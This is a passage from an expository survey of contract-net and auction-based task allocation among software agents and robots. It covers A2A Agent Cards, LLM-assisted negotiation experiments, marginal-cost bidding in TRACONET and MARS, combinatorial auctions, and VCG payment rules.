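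However, an agent that can read a message may still misunderstand it. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 18 current protocols for agents and found good support for delivering messages and checking their format, but little for establishing that both sides mean the same thing. In their example, a human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield, but the protocols have no built-in step for that question, so developers have to write it into prompts or surrounding software. In CNET, a node that didn't know a word couldn't bid, and the manager could at least see that bids were missing, whereas a language-model agent may guess the meaning and submit a confident bid for the wrong task.

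Free text also makes bidding more expensive. A CNET node could determine its eligibility by checking whether it had a sensor, but a language-model agent has to run a model to read the announcement and write a proposal. If that takes 2,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for model use, inviting bids from 100 agents for each of 1,000 tasks would use 200 million tokens before any work began. Inviting bids from five would use 10 million. Smith worried mainly about crowded channels, but for these agents the computation behind each message is likely to cost more than sending it.

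### Agent2Agent and its Agent Cards

The best-known current standard for messages between such agents is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google introduced in 2025. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for independent agents that may reveal nothing about their inner workings. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a standard address on its server. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description and version, the addresses and message formats the agent supports, and a list of its skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and tags. The project's *Agent discovery* page explains that other agents read the card to decide whether the agent suits a task and how to address it.

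A2A covers how agents find each other, agree on how to interact, manage tasks and exchange information securely, but it does not define a call for proposals, a bid or an award. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list 1.0.0 as the version the company's software supported on 2 November. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists signed cards and a better mechanism for extensions among the changes. Developers could use extensions to add bidding themselves.

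In Smith's terms, A2A supports focused addressing and directed contracts. A card for agent B could list "writes automated tests" as a skill, and the shop could send B the checkout tests on that basis. But the card describes B in general, so it wouldn't show that B has a long queue today or what these particular tests would cost. A signature lets the shop check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it, but B may still be worse at writing tests than the card suggests.

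Agents also have to agree on a version of the standard. According to a guide to A2A from the Agentic AI Foundation, a client must mark each request as version 1.0, because an unmarked request counts as version 0.3. The connection also fails if the client supports none of the message formats listed on an agent's card. These mismatches are a small modern example of the common-language problem, although developers can detect them before anyone awards a task.

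### Checking candidates before they negotiate

*Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer, ten-step procedure for agents that don't trust each other. The requesting agent looks up candidates in a directory and ranks them by ability, credentials, reputation and cost. It then opens encrypted sessions with a shortlist in three steps (request, offer and channel setup). Next it accepts one candidate and rejects the others, and the winner signs a binding commitment. After the work, the requester decides whether to accept the result, and the agents update the directory and the winner's reputation.

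ACNBP adds to Smith's protocol a directory, a way to confirm identities, and signed evidence of what each side agreed to. Ranking candidates from the directory first also reduces the number of resource-intensive negotiations. Huang and colleagues seem wrong to criticise the contract net for relying on static descriptions of ability, because Smith's bidders describe themselves afresh for each task, while a directory entry is likely to go out of date. Their objection to self-reporting is stronger, because FIPA's version cannot check whether a bidder can do what it promises. ACNBP calls for certificates, monitored tests and cryptographic proofs of ability.

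Huang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a worked example in which a legal agent needs a confidential contract translated into French. The agent finds four translators, drops one with weak security, and picks a government-certified service over a fast one and an expensive one. They report no measurements of cost or speed. They acknowledge that the procedure may be too slow for urgent work, that its checks may be hard to carry out in practice, and that the directory could become a single point of failure. It is also much easier to imagine a cryptographic proof that an agent holds a certificate than a proof that it translates contracts well.

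### Free-text proposals with fixed checks

Lajili and Brahmi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing*, use language models to negotiate but leave the final decision to ordinary code. They study edge computing, where small clusters of machines process data near its source as it arrives. An overloaded cluster sends the others a short call for proposals in natural language, and each replies with a proposal or a refusal. Code then removes every proposal that would break a limit on memory, processing power, privacy or time. If the remaining proposals are close or uncertain, the manager shares more information, such as a forecast or a reliability warning, and asks those bidders to revise. After at most three rounds, the code scores the remaining proposals and picks the best. The code also rejects or replaces any message whose figures contradict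 the measurements, so a persuasive but false proposal shouldn't win.

In one test, a sudden rise in workload over 300 seconds set off 23 attempts to move work elsewhere. Lajili and Brahmi compared three versions:

| | One round, fixed rules | Several rounds, fixed rules | Several rounds, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | 53% | 37% | 3% |
| Messages | 92 | 184 | 276 |
| Utility score | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

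That is 4, 8 and 12 messages per attempt. The language model also took 84 seconds in total, or about 3.6 seconds per attempt, which is long for data with tight deadlines. Lajili and Brahmi suggest using the model only for unclear cases.

The fall from 37% to 3% doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because that version also received warnings and other context that the rule-based versions did not. Lajili and Brahmi acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The gain from extra rounds is similarly hard to isolate, because the rule-based version with several rounds also had updated forecasts. When 20 agents handled 12 requests at once, a single round resolved none of the conflicts between them, several rounds of fixed rules resolved 86%, and the language model version resolved 91%. Both multi-round versions also reserved capacity after each award, which would by itself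 prevent many conflicts.

A further test with 25 cases kept the model the same and varied the number of rounds. With one round, the system chose the right destination 71% of the time and used 19,100 tokens. With several rounds, it was right 88% of the time and used 53,452 tokens. Fixed rules with several rounds were right 82% of the time and used no tokens. With so few cases, the six-point difference between the fixed rules and the model with several rounds amounts to one or two decisions.

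The same test gives some evidence on how well models write announcements. The larger model's calls scored only 56% for stating the right intent and including the necessary context. Better prompts raised the score to as much as 84% for some models, but clearer calls didn't always lead to better choices. One model chose the right destination 72% of the time when its calls scored 84%, and 92% of the time with a different prompt, when its calls scored 74%. The fixed checks may explain part of this, since they can remove a bad proposal even if the call was vague.

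### An auction for the right to speak

Another way to reduce communication is to make agents compete to send messages. In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built DALA, a system for groups of language-model agents that solve a problem by discussion. They gave each agent only part of the information, so the agents had to talk. Before speaking, an agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much the message would help the group. The system compares this prediction with those for the other drafts and divides the result by the message's length, so a short, useful message gets a high bid. A central auctioneer then chooses the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within a token budget. Depending on its bid, an agent sends a full message, a summary or a few keywords, or stays silent.

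On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DALA used about 6.2 million tokens and got 96.2% of the answers right. Its closest rival, AgentPrune-R, which removes some of the links between agents, used 7.5 million and got 95.8%. Three other multi-agent methods used between 14 and 26 million tokens and were less accurate. DALA thus used far fewer tokens than unrestricted discussion, but only about 17% fewer than the best alternative. A single agent used fewer still, 3.5 million, but got only 85.4% right.

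The agents said much less when their budget was small. On a general-knowledge test, they stayed silent 33% to 40% of the time with a budget of 100,000 tokens, depending on the subject, and 3% to 6% of the time with a million. When Fan and colleagues removed the charge for communication from the training, average token use across the two benchmarks almost doubled, from 3.2 to 6.2 million. Accuracy fell by seven to eight percentage points, apparently because unhelpful messages made the agents' answers worse.

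All of these experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may need less help to avoid sending unnecessary messages. The auction also takes place after agents have drafted their messages, so it spares them from reading weak messages but not from writing them. A contract net would save more computation if an agent could quickly determine, before writing a proposal, that it was unlikely to win.

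## Pricing tasks that depend on one another

Smith left designers to decide how agents calculate their bids. This is hardest when one task changes the cost of another. A van already going to a town can take a second parcel there for almost nothing, but a full van would need another trip. The usual answer is to bid the marginal cost, which Vidal presents as the simple option.

### Marginal cost

Write f(T) for what it costs an agent to do a set of tasks T in the cheapest way. Suppose the agent holds the set H and considers a further set S. Then

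cost of adding S = f(H with S) − f(H).

If S is already part of H, the agent can ask how much it would save by handing S to someone else:

saving from removing S = f(H) − f(H without S).

Suppose a dispatch centre, the potential contractor, has routes that cost $300, and one more delivery would raise this to $340. Its marginal cost for the delivery is $40. The manager, the centre that currently has the delivery, would save $90 without it. Both centres gain at any price between $40 and $90, and total transport costs fall by $50 whatever the price. A contract is therefore worthwhile when the manager saves more than the contractor spends. Each centre can calculate its own saving or cost using only its own routes. Whether a self-interested centre would bid its true marginal cost depends on the payment rule.

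### Trading deliveries between companies

Sandholm (1993) used this rule in TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries automatically. Each centre has its own trucks and customers, but the centres' areas overlap, so several centres could often make the same delivery. Each centre plans routes for its own deliveries before trading. Every delivery is always on some truck's route, so the centres can stop trading at any time and still have a workable plan. Trucks can leave and new orders can arrive between contracts.

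In the simplest version, a centre randomly picks one of its deliveries that ends in another centre's main area. It estimates how much it would save by giving the delivery away, and announces that amount as its maximum price to the centres that serve the destination. Each of them estimates its own cost of adding the delivery and bids that amount if it is below the maximum. After a fixed wait, the announcing centre, as manager, takes the lowest bid if the contract would still save it money. Unlike Smith's managers, it also notifies the losers, because a centre that thinks its losing bid might still win will misprice its next bids.

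In the experiments, the manager paid a price halfway between its announced maximum and the winning bid, which split the gain equally. Sandholm thought paying the winner its own bid would be closer to how competing firms make contracts.

Computing f exactly means finding the best possible routes, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of deliveries. TRACONET therefore estimated marginal costs by adding a delivery to the current routes, or removing one, without rearranging the rest. This is fast, but the estimate can be wrong, so a centre could sign a contract that a better planner would have turned down.

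### Bidding while other bids are pending

A larger source of error is that a centre often has to price a delivery before it knows which others it will have. Suppose it has bid for delivery X and is now pricing delivery Y to the same town. Y will add $20 to its costs if it wins X, but $100 if it loses X, because Y will then need its own trip. Sandholm called the lowest possible figure the opportunistic price and the highest the safe price. Bids are binding, so a centre that bids $20 for Y will lose $80 if it wins Y but not X. If it bids $100, it may lose Y to a rival that bids $60, even if it wins X and could have delivered Y for $20.

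A centre that assumes its other bids will fail may set its price too low. If X would fill the truck, Y might cost $20 without X and $150 with it. To find the safe price, the centre has to consider every combination of pending bids that it might win. Ten pending bids give 1,024 combinations, and for each one the centre has to work out its routes with and without Y. The manager has a similar problem, because a delivery that looks expensive to keep may become cheap if the manager wins another one nearby.

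TRACONET's centres priced each delivery as if they would win none of their pending bids. This takes little computation and is nearly accurate when there are so many bidders that any one bid seldom wins, but centres sometimes had to accept deliveries at a loss. Non-binding bids would not have solved the problem, because the manager would have had to keep the delivery in its own routes until the winner confirmed, and those routes could change in the meantime.

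Sandholm compared this approach with one in which each centre could have only one announcement and one bid open at a time. With that limit, every centre's costs fell steadily. With many bids open, costs sometimes rose because of the loss-making awards, but they fell faster overall. Sandholm measured speed in passes through a centre's cycle of bidding, awarding and announcing. Centres limited to one open bid completed more passes in the same time, so the difference in real time was probably smaller.

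Pending bids also caused congestion. Before bidding, a centre checked that it could still make all its deliveries if every pending bid won. This check took longer as pending bids accumulated, and meanwhile more announcements arrived, which led to more bids. Some centres fell further behind as a result. Sandholm fixed this by having centres ignore announcements older than a time limit, since replies to them would probably arrive too late.

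The main test used a week of real data from five centres around Finland, with 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles. One company owned three of the centres and another owned two. Sandholm reported considerable savings in transport costs, with individual figures from 5% to 17%, within a reasonable time for such a large problem. Each centre went through its cycle 100 to 200 times in half an hour. The centres started from routes that each had planned separately with a quick heuristic. Trading therefore improved on working alone, but the test did not measure how close the result came to the best plan for all five centres together. Some of the savings may also have come from trades between centres owned by the same company, which a central planner at that company could have made.

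### When no single trade helps

Trading one delivery at a time can get stuck. Take two agents with these costs:

| | Task 1 only | Task 2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $5 | $5 | $6 |
| Agent B | $4 | $4 | $8 |

If a manager auctions task 1 first, B wins it with a bid of $4 against A's $5. Task 2 then costs B another $4 and would cost A $5, so B wins that as well. The total cost is $8, although A could do both tasks for $6.

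B cannot fix this by offering A only one task, because B would save $4 and A would spend $5. If B offers both tasks together, B saves $8 and A spends $6, so they can agree on any price between $6 and $8.

Sandholm called an allocation k-optimal if no two agents can gain by moving any set of k tasks from one to the other. When B has both tasks, the allocation is 1-optimal but not 2-optimal. An allocation can also be 2-optimal but not 1-optimal. In the online shop's original table, A and B could each do the repair and the tests for a total of $9. If A has both, moving the pair to B saves nothing, but moving only the tests saves A $5 and costs B $3. A system that moves tasks only in pairs would miss this $2 gain. The best allocation has to be k-optimal for every k.

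Checking every possible set of deliveries quickly becomes impractical. A centre with 200 deliveries has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. TRACONET's more refined versions looked for promising groups instead. One version started with a delivery and considered adding the next stop on the same route. It announced the two together if removing both would save more than a fixed multiple of the saving from removing the first alone. If a truck visits a remote town to make two deliveries, removing either one saves little because the truck still has to go there, but removing both saves the whole trip.

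Some improvements require tasks to move in both directions. Suppose two trucks each have room for one crate, and each carries a crate that it can deliver for $5 but the other could deliver for $3. A one-way transfer is impossible because both trucks are full, but a swap reduces the total cost from $10 to $6. With three trucks, swaps may not be enough. Say each truck can deliver its own crate for $5, the next truck's crate for $3, and the remaining one for $9. Any swap between two trucks raises their combined cost from $10 to $12. If all three trade at once, each taking the next truck's crate, the total falls from $15 to $9.

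Sandholm's later paper *Contract Types for Satisficing Task Allocation* (1998) sorts contracts accordingly:

| Contract type | What moves |
|---|---|
| Original | One task, from one agent to another |
| Cluster | Two or more tasks, from one agent to another |
| Swap | One task in each direction between two agents |
| Multi-agent | Single tasks among at least three agents |

The paper proves that these four types are not enough, whether agents have only one of them or all four as separate options. For example, exchanging two crates for one fits none of the four types. Trading is certain to reach the cheapest allocation only if a single contract can combine all four features, so that any number of tasks can move among any number of agents at once. Without such contracts, agents that refuse to lose money will never reach the cheapest allocation for some combinations of task costs and starting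 allocations.

The positive half of the theorem has a short proof. Every contract that benefits its parties lowers the total cost, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation, and with finitely many tasks and agents they must eventually stop. They cannot stop before the optimum, because a single large contract could move them to it and leave a saving to divide among them. But finding that contract may mean solving the entire assignment problem, which is what the agents were trying to avoid. In practice, the theorem is more useful for identifying the kind of contract a stuck system lacks.

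### Combining trades in MARS

*Cooperative Transportation Scheduling*, by Fischer, Müller and Pischel, describes MARS, a system that can accept trades that make sense only in combination. MARS simulates shipping companies and their trucks. The trucks keep the route plans and the companies do no scheduling themselves, so a company that receives an order has to ask its trucks what the order would cost.

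The extended contract net protocol lets a company split an order that is too big for one truck. Suppose a customer wants 20 tonnes moved. Truck 1 offers to take 12 tonnes for $240, or $20 a tonne, and Truck 2 offers to take 10 tonnes for $230, or $23 a tonne. The company provisionally accepts Truck 1's offer because it has the lowest cost per tonne, and announces the remaining 8 tonnes. Truck 2 now bids $190 for those, and the company bases its offer to the customer on the total cost of $430. Each truck keeps a copy of its old plan in case the customer declines. With this procedure, the company doesn't have to find the best combination of partial bids, which is a hard problem. Each chosen bid except the last is locally the best choice, but the last may fit badly because it has to cover whatever is left.

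The trucks then improve the plan through simulated trading, a method that Fischer and colleagues adapted from earlier work on parallel computers. In each round, the company asks its trucks for offers to sell or buy an order. A seller states what it would save, and a buyer states what it would spend. Each truck calculates its later offers as if its earlier ones had gone through, so the company cannot accept a later offer without the earlier ones it depends on. The company searches for a set of trades that meets this condition and in which total savings exceed total spending.

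With the costs from the table, B would save $4 by selling task 1 to A and another $4 by then selling task 2. Taking on task 1 would cost A $5, and adding task 2 would cost it $1 more. The first trade therefore loses $1 and the second gains $3. The company would reject the first trade by itself but accept the two together for a gain of $2.

The search takes exponential time in the worst case. Fischer and colleagues found it manageable because few offers matched and they did not let trucks split orders at this stage. They reported that trading improved the initial plans significantly. The same procedure can move orders from a truck stuck in traffic to other trucks. It requires trucks to accept deals that lose them money if the company gains overall, which is reasonable within one firm. Separate companies in MARS bargained over individual orders instead.

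### Parallel, sequential and combinatorial auctions

An allocation is less likely to need repair if the first auction accounts for the links between tasks. Suppose two robots stand at positions 0 and 10 on a line, with tasks at 4 and 6. The goal is to minimize the distance the robots travel, and they don't have to return.

In a parallel auction, the robots bid on all the tasks at the same time, pricing each one as if it were the only task. The left robot bids 4 for the task at 4 and 6 for the task at 6, and the right robot bids 6 and 4 for the same two tasks. Each robot wins the task nearer to it, and they travel a total distance of 8.

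A sequential single-item auction awards one task per round, and robots include the tasks they have already won when they calculate their next bids. In the first round, each robot's lowest bid is 4. If the left robot wins the task at position 4, it needs to travel only 2 more to reach the task at position 6, while the right robot would need to travel 4. The left robot therefore wins both tasks, and the total distance is 6.

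In a combinatorial auction, robots can bid on packages, which are sets of tasks, and the auctioneer chooses the combination of bids that covers every task at the lowest total. The left and right robots each bid 6 for the pair. Either bid is lower than the total for splitting the tasks, so the total is again 6.

| | Parallel | Sequential | Combinatorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of a bid | Each task separately | One more task, given those already won | Any set of tasks |
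| Total cost for the robots on a line | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Total cost for agents A and B above | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Bids with 3 robots and 10 tasks | 30 | 30 | Up to 3,069 |

The figure for sequential auctions assumes that each robot submits only its lowest bid in each round, which is enough because only the lowest bid overall can win.

The sequential auction fails for A and B because A saves money only after it has won a task, and it never wins the first one. A could gamble by bidding $3 for task 1, expecting task 2 to cost it only $1 more. But if someone else takes task 2 for 50 cents, A has to do a $5 job for $3. To bid well, A would have to predict the others' later bids, which depend on similar predictions. A package bid of $6 for both tasks removes the risk of winning only task 1.

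### Guarantees for robot routing

Parallel auctions can do much worse than in the example. Suppose ten robots stand on a circle with a radius of 10 metres, and ten tasks lie close together at the centre, each slightly nearer to a different robot. A parallel auction sends all ten robots to the centre, and together they travel almost 100 metres. One robot could do all the tasks by travelling little more than 10 metres. The ratio between these distances grows without limit as the number of robots increases.

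Lagoudakis, Koenig and colleagues proved in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (2005) that sequential auctions give a total distance of at most twice the minimum if each robot bids the increase in its own route length. A robot can always detour from a point on its route to the nearest unassigned task and back, so the winning bid in each round is at most twice the shortest gap between the places already on a route and the unassigned tasks. The best possible routes must also bridge these gaps, and their total length is at least the sum of the gaps.

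The auction's result can still be far from optimal. For example, suppose two robots start at 0 and 2 on a line, with tasks at 1 and −1. In the first round, the left robot bids 1 for each task, and the right robot bids 1 for the task at 1. If the tie-break gives that task to the left robot, adding the task at −1 lengthens its route by 2, while the right robot would have to travel 3 to get there. The left robot therefore does both tasks and travels 3. Under either of the other tie-breaks, each robot would do one task and travel 1, for a total of 2.

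The factor-of-two guarantee relies on all costs being distances. Suppose A can do any number of tasks for $5 in total, while B charges $4 for each. With ten tasks, B wins every round and the total is $40, eight times the minimum. If B's $4 were instead the cost of travelling to ten tasks in the same place, the tasks after the first would add nothing, and the total would be $4. Costs for software tasks may not behave like distances, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

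The bidding rule also has to match the goal. If a warehouse needs everything finished quickly, the longest route matters more than the total distance. In the example with tasks at 4 and 6, splitting the tasks between the robots finishes the work after 4 units of travel, while the plan with less total travel takes 6. Robots can achieve the faster result in a sequential auction by bidding the full length of their new route instead of just the increase. In the second round, the left robot then bids 6 and loses to the right robot's bid of 4.

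A bound on the total distance gives only a weak bound on the longest route. With n robots, the smallest possible total is at most n times the best achievable longest route. If an auction's total is twice the smallest possible, its longest route could therefore be up to 2n times the best achievable length, or 20 times with ten robots.

### Choosing winners among package bids

Package bids let bidders state how tasks interact, but the auctioneer then has a harder problem. Suppose four delivery routes attract these bids:

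| Package | Price |
|---|---|
| Routes 1 and 2 | $9 |
| Routes 3 and 4 | $9 |
| Routes 2 and 3 | $8 |
| Route 1 | $7 |
| Route 4 | $7 |

The bid for routes 2 and 3 is the cheapest per route, but accepting it forces the auctioneer to buy routes 1 and 4 separately, for a total of $22. The first two bids cover all four routes for $18. Whether a bid is worth accepting therefore depends on which other bids can be combined with it, and the number of combinations can double with each additional bid.

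Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad (1998), in *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions*, showed that choosing the winners is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also identified restrictions that make it easy, such as allowing only packages of items that are adjacent in a fixed order. Modern optimisation software often solves large auctions anyway, because real bids are seldom as hard to process as the worst case. Bidders can also face a lot of computation, because 20 tasks form more than a million possible packages, and in a delivery auction a bidder has to plan routes to price each one.

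Freight companies have nevertheless found package bids worthwhile. A shipper, a company with goods to move, typically buys transport by the lane, a regular route from one place to another. A carrier that wins a lane from Chicago to Dallas needs freight for the trip back, or its trucks return empty. If each lane is auctioned separately, the carrier has to guess whether it will win a return lane. A package bid can cover both directions. Sheffi (2004), in *Combinatorial Auctions in the Procurement of Transportation Services*, calls the savings from serving lanes that fit together economies of scope, and says that combinatorial auctions can lower shippers' costs and protect carriers from winning lanes that do not suit their networks.

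Sears Logistics Services, which arranged trucking for the American retailer Sears, put 854 lanes into such an auction in the 1990s. The annual cost of those lanes fell from about $190 million to $165 million, a saving of 13%, and later auctions saved at a similar rate. Sears had previously negotiated with carriers one at a time, so part of the saving may have come from open competition rather than from package bids.

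### Auctions among real robots

Robot teams often use a much simpler method. *Sold!* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2002) presented MURDOCH, a version of the contract net for physical robots. It announces each task only to robots that have the resources the task needs, such as a camera or a gripper. Those robots calculate how well suited they are, for example from their distance to an object, and the best-suited robot wins the task. MURDOCH auctions tasks one at a time as they arrive, and the robots do not trade them afterwards. In one experiment, a robot with a view of the goal directed two others that pushed a box, and the team could continue after the experimenters disabled one of the pushers.

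MURDOCH avoids most of the pricing problem because a robot working on one task does not build up a list of others. Gerkey and Matarić (2004) separated such cases from harder ones in *A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*. They classified problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at the same time, whether a task needs several robots, and whether the system assigns only current tasks or also plans future ones. This gives eight classes. In the easiest, each robot does one task at a time, each task needs one robot, and the system assigns only current tasks. Standard methods quickly find the best assignment for this class if all the tasks are known. Once robots have schedules of future tasks, or tasks need teams, the problem is generally NP-hard.

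The taxonomy does not cover whether a robot's tasks affect each other's costs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) adds this. It distinguishes independent tasks from those that interact within one robot's schedule, as deliveries do, or across several robots' schedules, as when one robot cannot start until another has cleared the way.

### Agreeing without an auctioneer

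A sequential auction normally needs someone to compare the bids in each round. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removed this requirement with the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Robots communicate only with their neighbours, and the algorithm alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each robot builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle. Its bid for a task is the amount the task would add to its score, so here high bids win. The robot repeatedly adds the task for which its bid is highest, as long as that bid beats the highest it has heard of for that task. In the second phase, neighbours exchange lists of the highest known bids, who made them, and how recent the information is. A robot that finds it has been outbid on a task drops that task and every task it added later, then starts adding tasks again.

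Suppose a robot has chosen tasks X, Y and Z in that order, and then learns of a higher bid for Y. It keeps X but drops Y and Z, because its bid for Z assumed a route that included Y and is no longer valid. TRACONET's centres had the same problem with pending bids, but their offers were binding, so they could not correct them.

Choi, Brunet and How proved that the robots reach an assignment in which no two claim the same task and the total score is at least half the maximum. This assignment matches what a central auctioneer would get by always accepting the highest remaining bid. With m tasks and a network that messages can cross in at most D steps, the robots agree within about m × D rounds of communication. For 20 tasks and a network four steps across, the limit is about 80 rounds.

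These guarantees hold only if the network is connected and the scoring rule has diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable to a robot because it has taken on others. A reward that shrinks the later a robot arrives meets this condition, because extra stops cannot make the robot arrive sooner. Scoring by fuel use can violate it, since the robot at 0 uses 6 units of fuel to go straight to the task at 6 but only 2 more to get there after the task at 4.

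Agent A's costs violate it too. If each task is worth $10, A gains $5 from its first task and $9 from its second, while B gains $6 from each. Always taking the highest bid gives B both tasks for a total gain of $12, but giving both to A would have gained $14. The loss is small here, but in such cases the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach half the maximum gain, and robots may keep outbidding each other without agreeing. *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2012) restored agreement by not letting a robot's later bids exceed its earlier ones. A would then bid at most $5 for its second task, so the robots would settle on an assignment, but A still could not express how well the two tasks fit together.

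The robots must also score tasks using the same facts for the result to be at least half of the true maximum. If one robot has an outdated map, the robots can still agree on who does what, because they compare only their bids. But a robot that underestimates its distance to a task may win it over a closer robot.

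## Payment rules and truthful bids

Marginal costs help a manager only if bidders report them honestly. The manager can reasonably assume they do when one owner builds all the agents to cooperate, as with the trucks in MARS, but not when each owner keeps its own agent's profit. A single owner can also accidentally encourage misreporting, for example by giving a larger computing budget to the agents that win the most work. In such cases the designer needs a truthful mechanism, a set of award and payment rules under which no bidder gains by misreporting what it knows.

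### Why bidders add a margin

If the winner receives the price it bid, an honest bid never earns a profit, so bidders ask for more than their costs. How much more depends on what they believe about their rivals. Suppose the repair costs A $4, and all A knows about B is that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. Suppose also that B always bids halfway between its cost and $10. If A bids b dollars, with b between 5 and 10, it wins with probability (10 − b)/5, so its average profit is

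(b − 4) × (10 − b)/5.

A's average profit is highest at b = 7, where A wins 60% of the time and makes $1.80 on average. This bid is halfway between A's cost and $10, so when both agents follow the halfway rule, neither can do better by changing its bid. With n bidders, each bids its cost plus 1/n of the distance between its cost and the maximum. A would bid $6 against two rivals and $4.60 against nine. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the corresponding formula for auctions that sell an item to the highest bidder, where the best bid is (n − 1)/n of what the item is worth to the bidder.

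Margins do little harm if all agents calculate them in the same way, because the agent with the lowest cost still makes the lowest bid. But agents with different beliefs add different margins, and then an agent with a higher cost can win, as when A asked for $6.50 and lost the repair to B.

### The second-price rule

In a second-price (Vickrey) procurement auction, the lowest bidder wins and the manager pays it the second-lowest bid. If A bids $4 and B bids $6, A does the repair and receives $6.

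A does best to bid its true cost of $4 because its bid affects whether it wins, while the lowest rival bid sets how much it receives. A profits from the job only if that rival bid is above $4, and bidding $4 wins it the job in just those cases. If A bid $5, it would still receive $6 against B's $6, but it would lose a profitable job if B had bid $4.50. If A bid $3, the result would change only when B bid between $3 and $4, and A would then win a job that paid less than it cost. This holds whatever the rivals bid, so A doesn't need to predict their bids.

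The manager could not get A's work for $4 by paying winners their own bids, because A would then bid $7 in the example above. The second-price rule pays A $6 here, and it also pays $7 on average when A wins, since B's cost is then equally likely to be anywhere between $4 and $10.

The manager also has an incentive to cheat. After seeing A's bid of $4, it could invent a losing bid of $4.01 and save almost $2. *MAGNET* (Collins, Tsvetovatyy and colleagues, 1998) puts a trusted intermediary between the manager and the bidders. The intermediary verifies identities, hides each bidder's private data from the others, refuses bids after the deadline, and can act as the auctioneer in a Vickrey auction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes message formats that would let agents hold sealed-bid auctions over A2A. Each bidder first sends a coded fingerprint of its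 bid, and software later checks that the revealed bid matches the fingerprint, so a bidder cannot change its bid after learning what others offered.

### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, or VCG payment, extends the second-price rule to several tasks whose costs may interact. Every agent reports what each set of tasks would cost it. The manager chooses the assignment with the lowest total cost and pays each agent

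(lowest total cost if that agent had not taken part) − (cost to the other agents in the chosen assignment).

In the example from the discussion of interacting tasks, agent A can do either task for $5 or both for $6, and agent B can do either for $4 or both for $8. The cheapest assignment gives both tasks to A. Without A, B would have done them for $8, and in the chosen assignment B has no costs, so A receives $8 − $0 = $8 and makes a profit of $2. Without B, A would still have done both tasks for $6, so B receives $6 − $6 = $0.

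The two agents could try various lies:

| Lie | Who does the work | Liar's payment | Liar's true cost | Liar's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claims that both tasks together cost it $7 | A does both | $8 | $6 | $2, as before |
| A claims that task 1 alone costs it $1 | A does task 1, B does task 2 | $4 | $5 | −$1 |
| B claims that both tasks together cost it $5 | B does both | $6 | $8 | −$2 |
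| B claims that task 1 alone costs it 50 cents | B does task 1, A does task 2 | $1 | $4 | −$3 |

No other lie earns an agent more than bidding its true cost. The agent's profit is its payment minus its true cost, which equals the lowest total cost without the agent minus the total cost of the chosen assignment. The agent cannot affect the first total, so it profits most when the chosen assignment has the lowest possible total cost. The manager will pick that assignment if the agent bids truthfully.

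### What can go wrong

Paying agents enough to make them bid honestly can be expensive. In the online shop's original table, A repairs the payment page for $4 and B writes the tests for $3. Either agent could have done both jobs for $9, so A receives $9 − $3 = $6 and B receives $9 − $4 = $5. The shop pays $11 in total, which is more than the $7 the work costs the agents and the $9 it would have cost either agent to do both jobs. The overpayment shrinks when other agents can do each task at close to the winner's cost.

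Bidders can also collude. Suppose A and B agree that each will claim a cost of $20 for the job it isn't going to get. The assignment stays the same, but the cheapest assignment without A now costs $23, so A receives $20. B also receives $20, and the shop pays $40 in total. The agents don't have to pay each other, and neither gains by breaking the agreement, because each agent's exaggeration raises only the other's payment. A price ceiling limits the damage. If the shop refuses to pay more than $7 for either job, it pays at most $14 in total.

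A bidder with two names can do something similar on its own. In the earlier example of interacting tasks, A should do both tasks. Suppose B registers as two agents, and each bids $1 for a different task. Their total of $2 beats A's $6. Without either one's bid, the cheapest total would have been $6, so each receives $6 − $1 = $5. B collects $10 for work that costs it $8. The manager pays $2 more than it would have paid A and gets a worse assignment. Software can easily create new accounts, so identity checks like MAGNET's matter more in a market of AI agents than in one of shipping companies.

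The proof also requires the manager to find the cheapest assignment exactly. Suppose it instead awards the same two tasks one at a time and calculates payments the same way. With honest bids, B wins both and A earns nothing. If A falsely claims that task 1 alone costs it $3, it wins task 1, then wins task 2 for another $3, and receives $8 for work that costs it $6. A designer who replaces the exact solution with a fast approximation can therefore lose the guarantee of honesty without noticing.

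### Algorithmic mechanism design

Nisan and Ronen took up this conflict between incentives and computation in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001), which gave the field its name. The field looks for truthful rules that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. In their main example, a manager wants to schedule tasks on machines with different owners so that the last task finishes as early as possible, but only the owners know how long each task would take on their machines.

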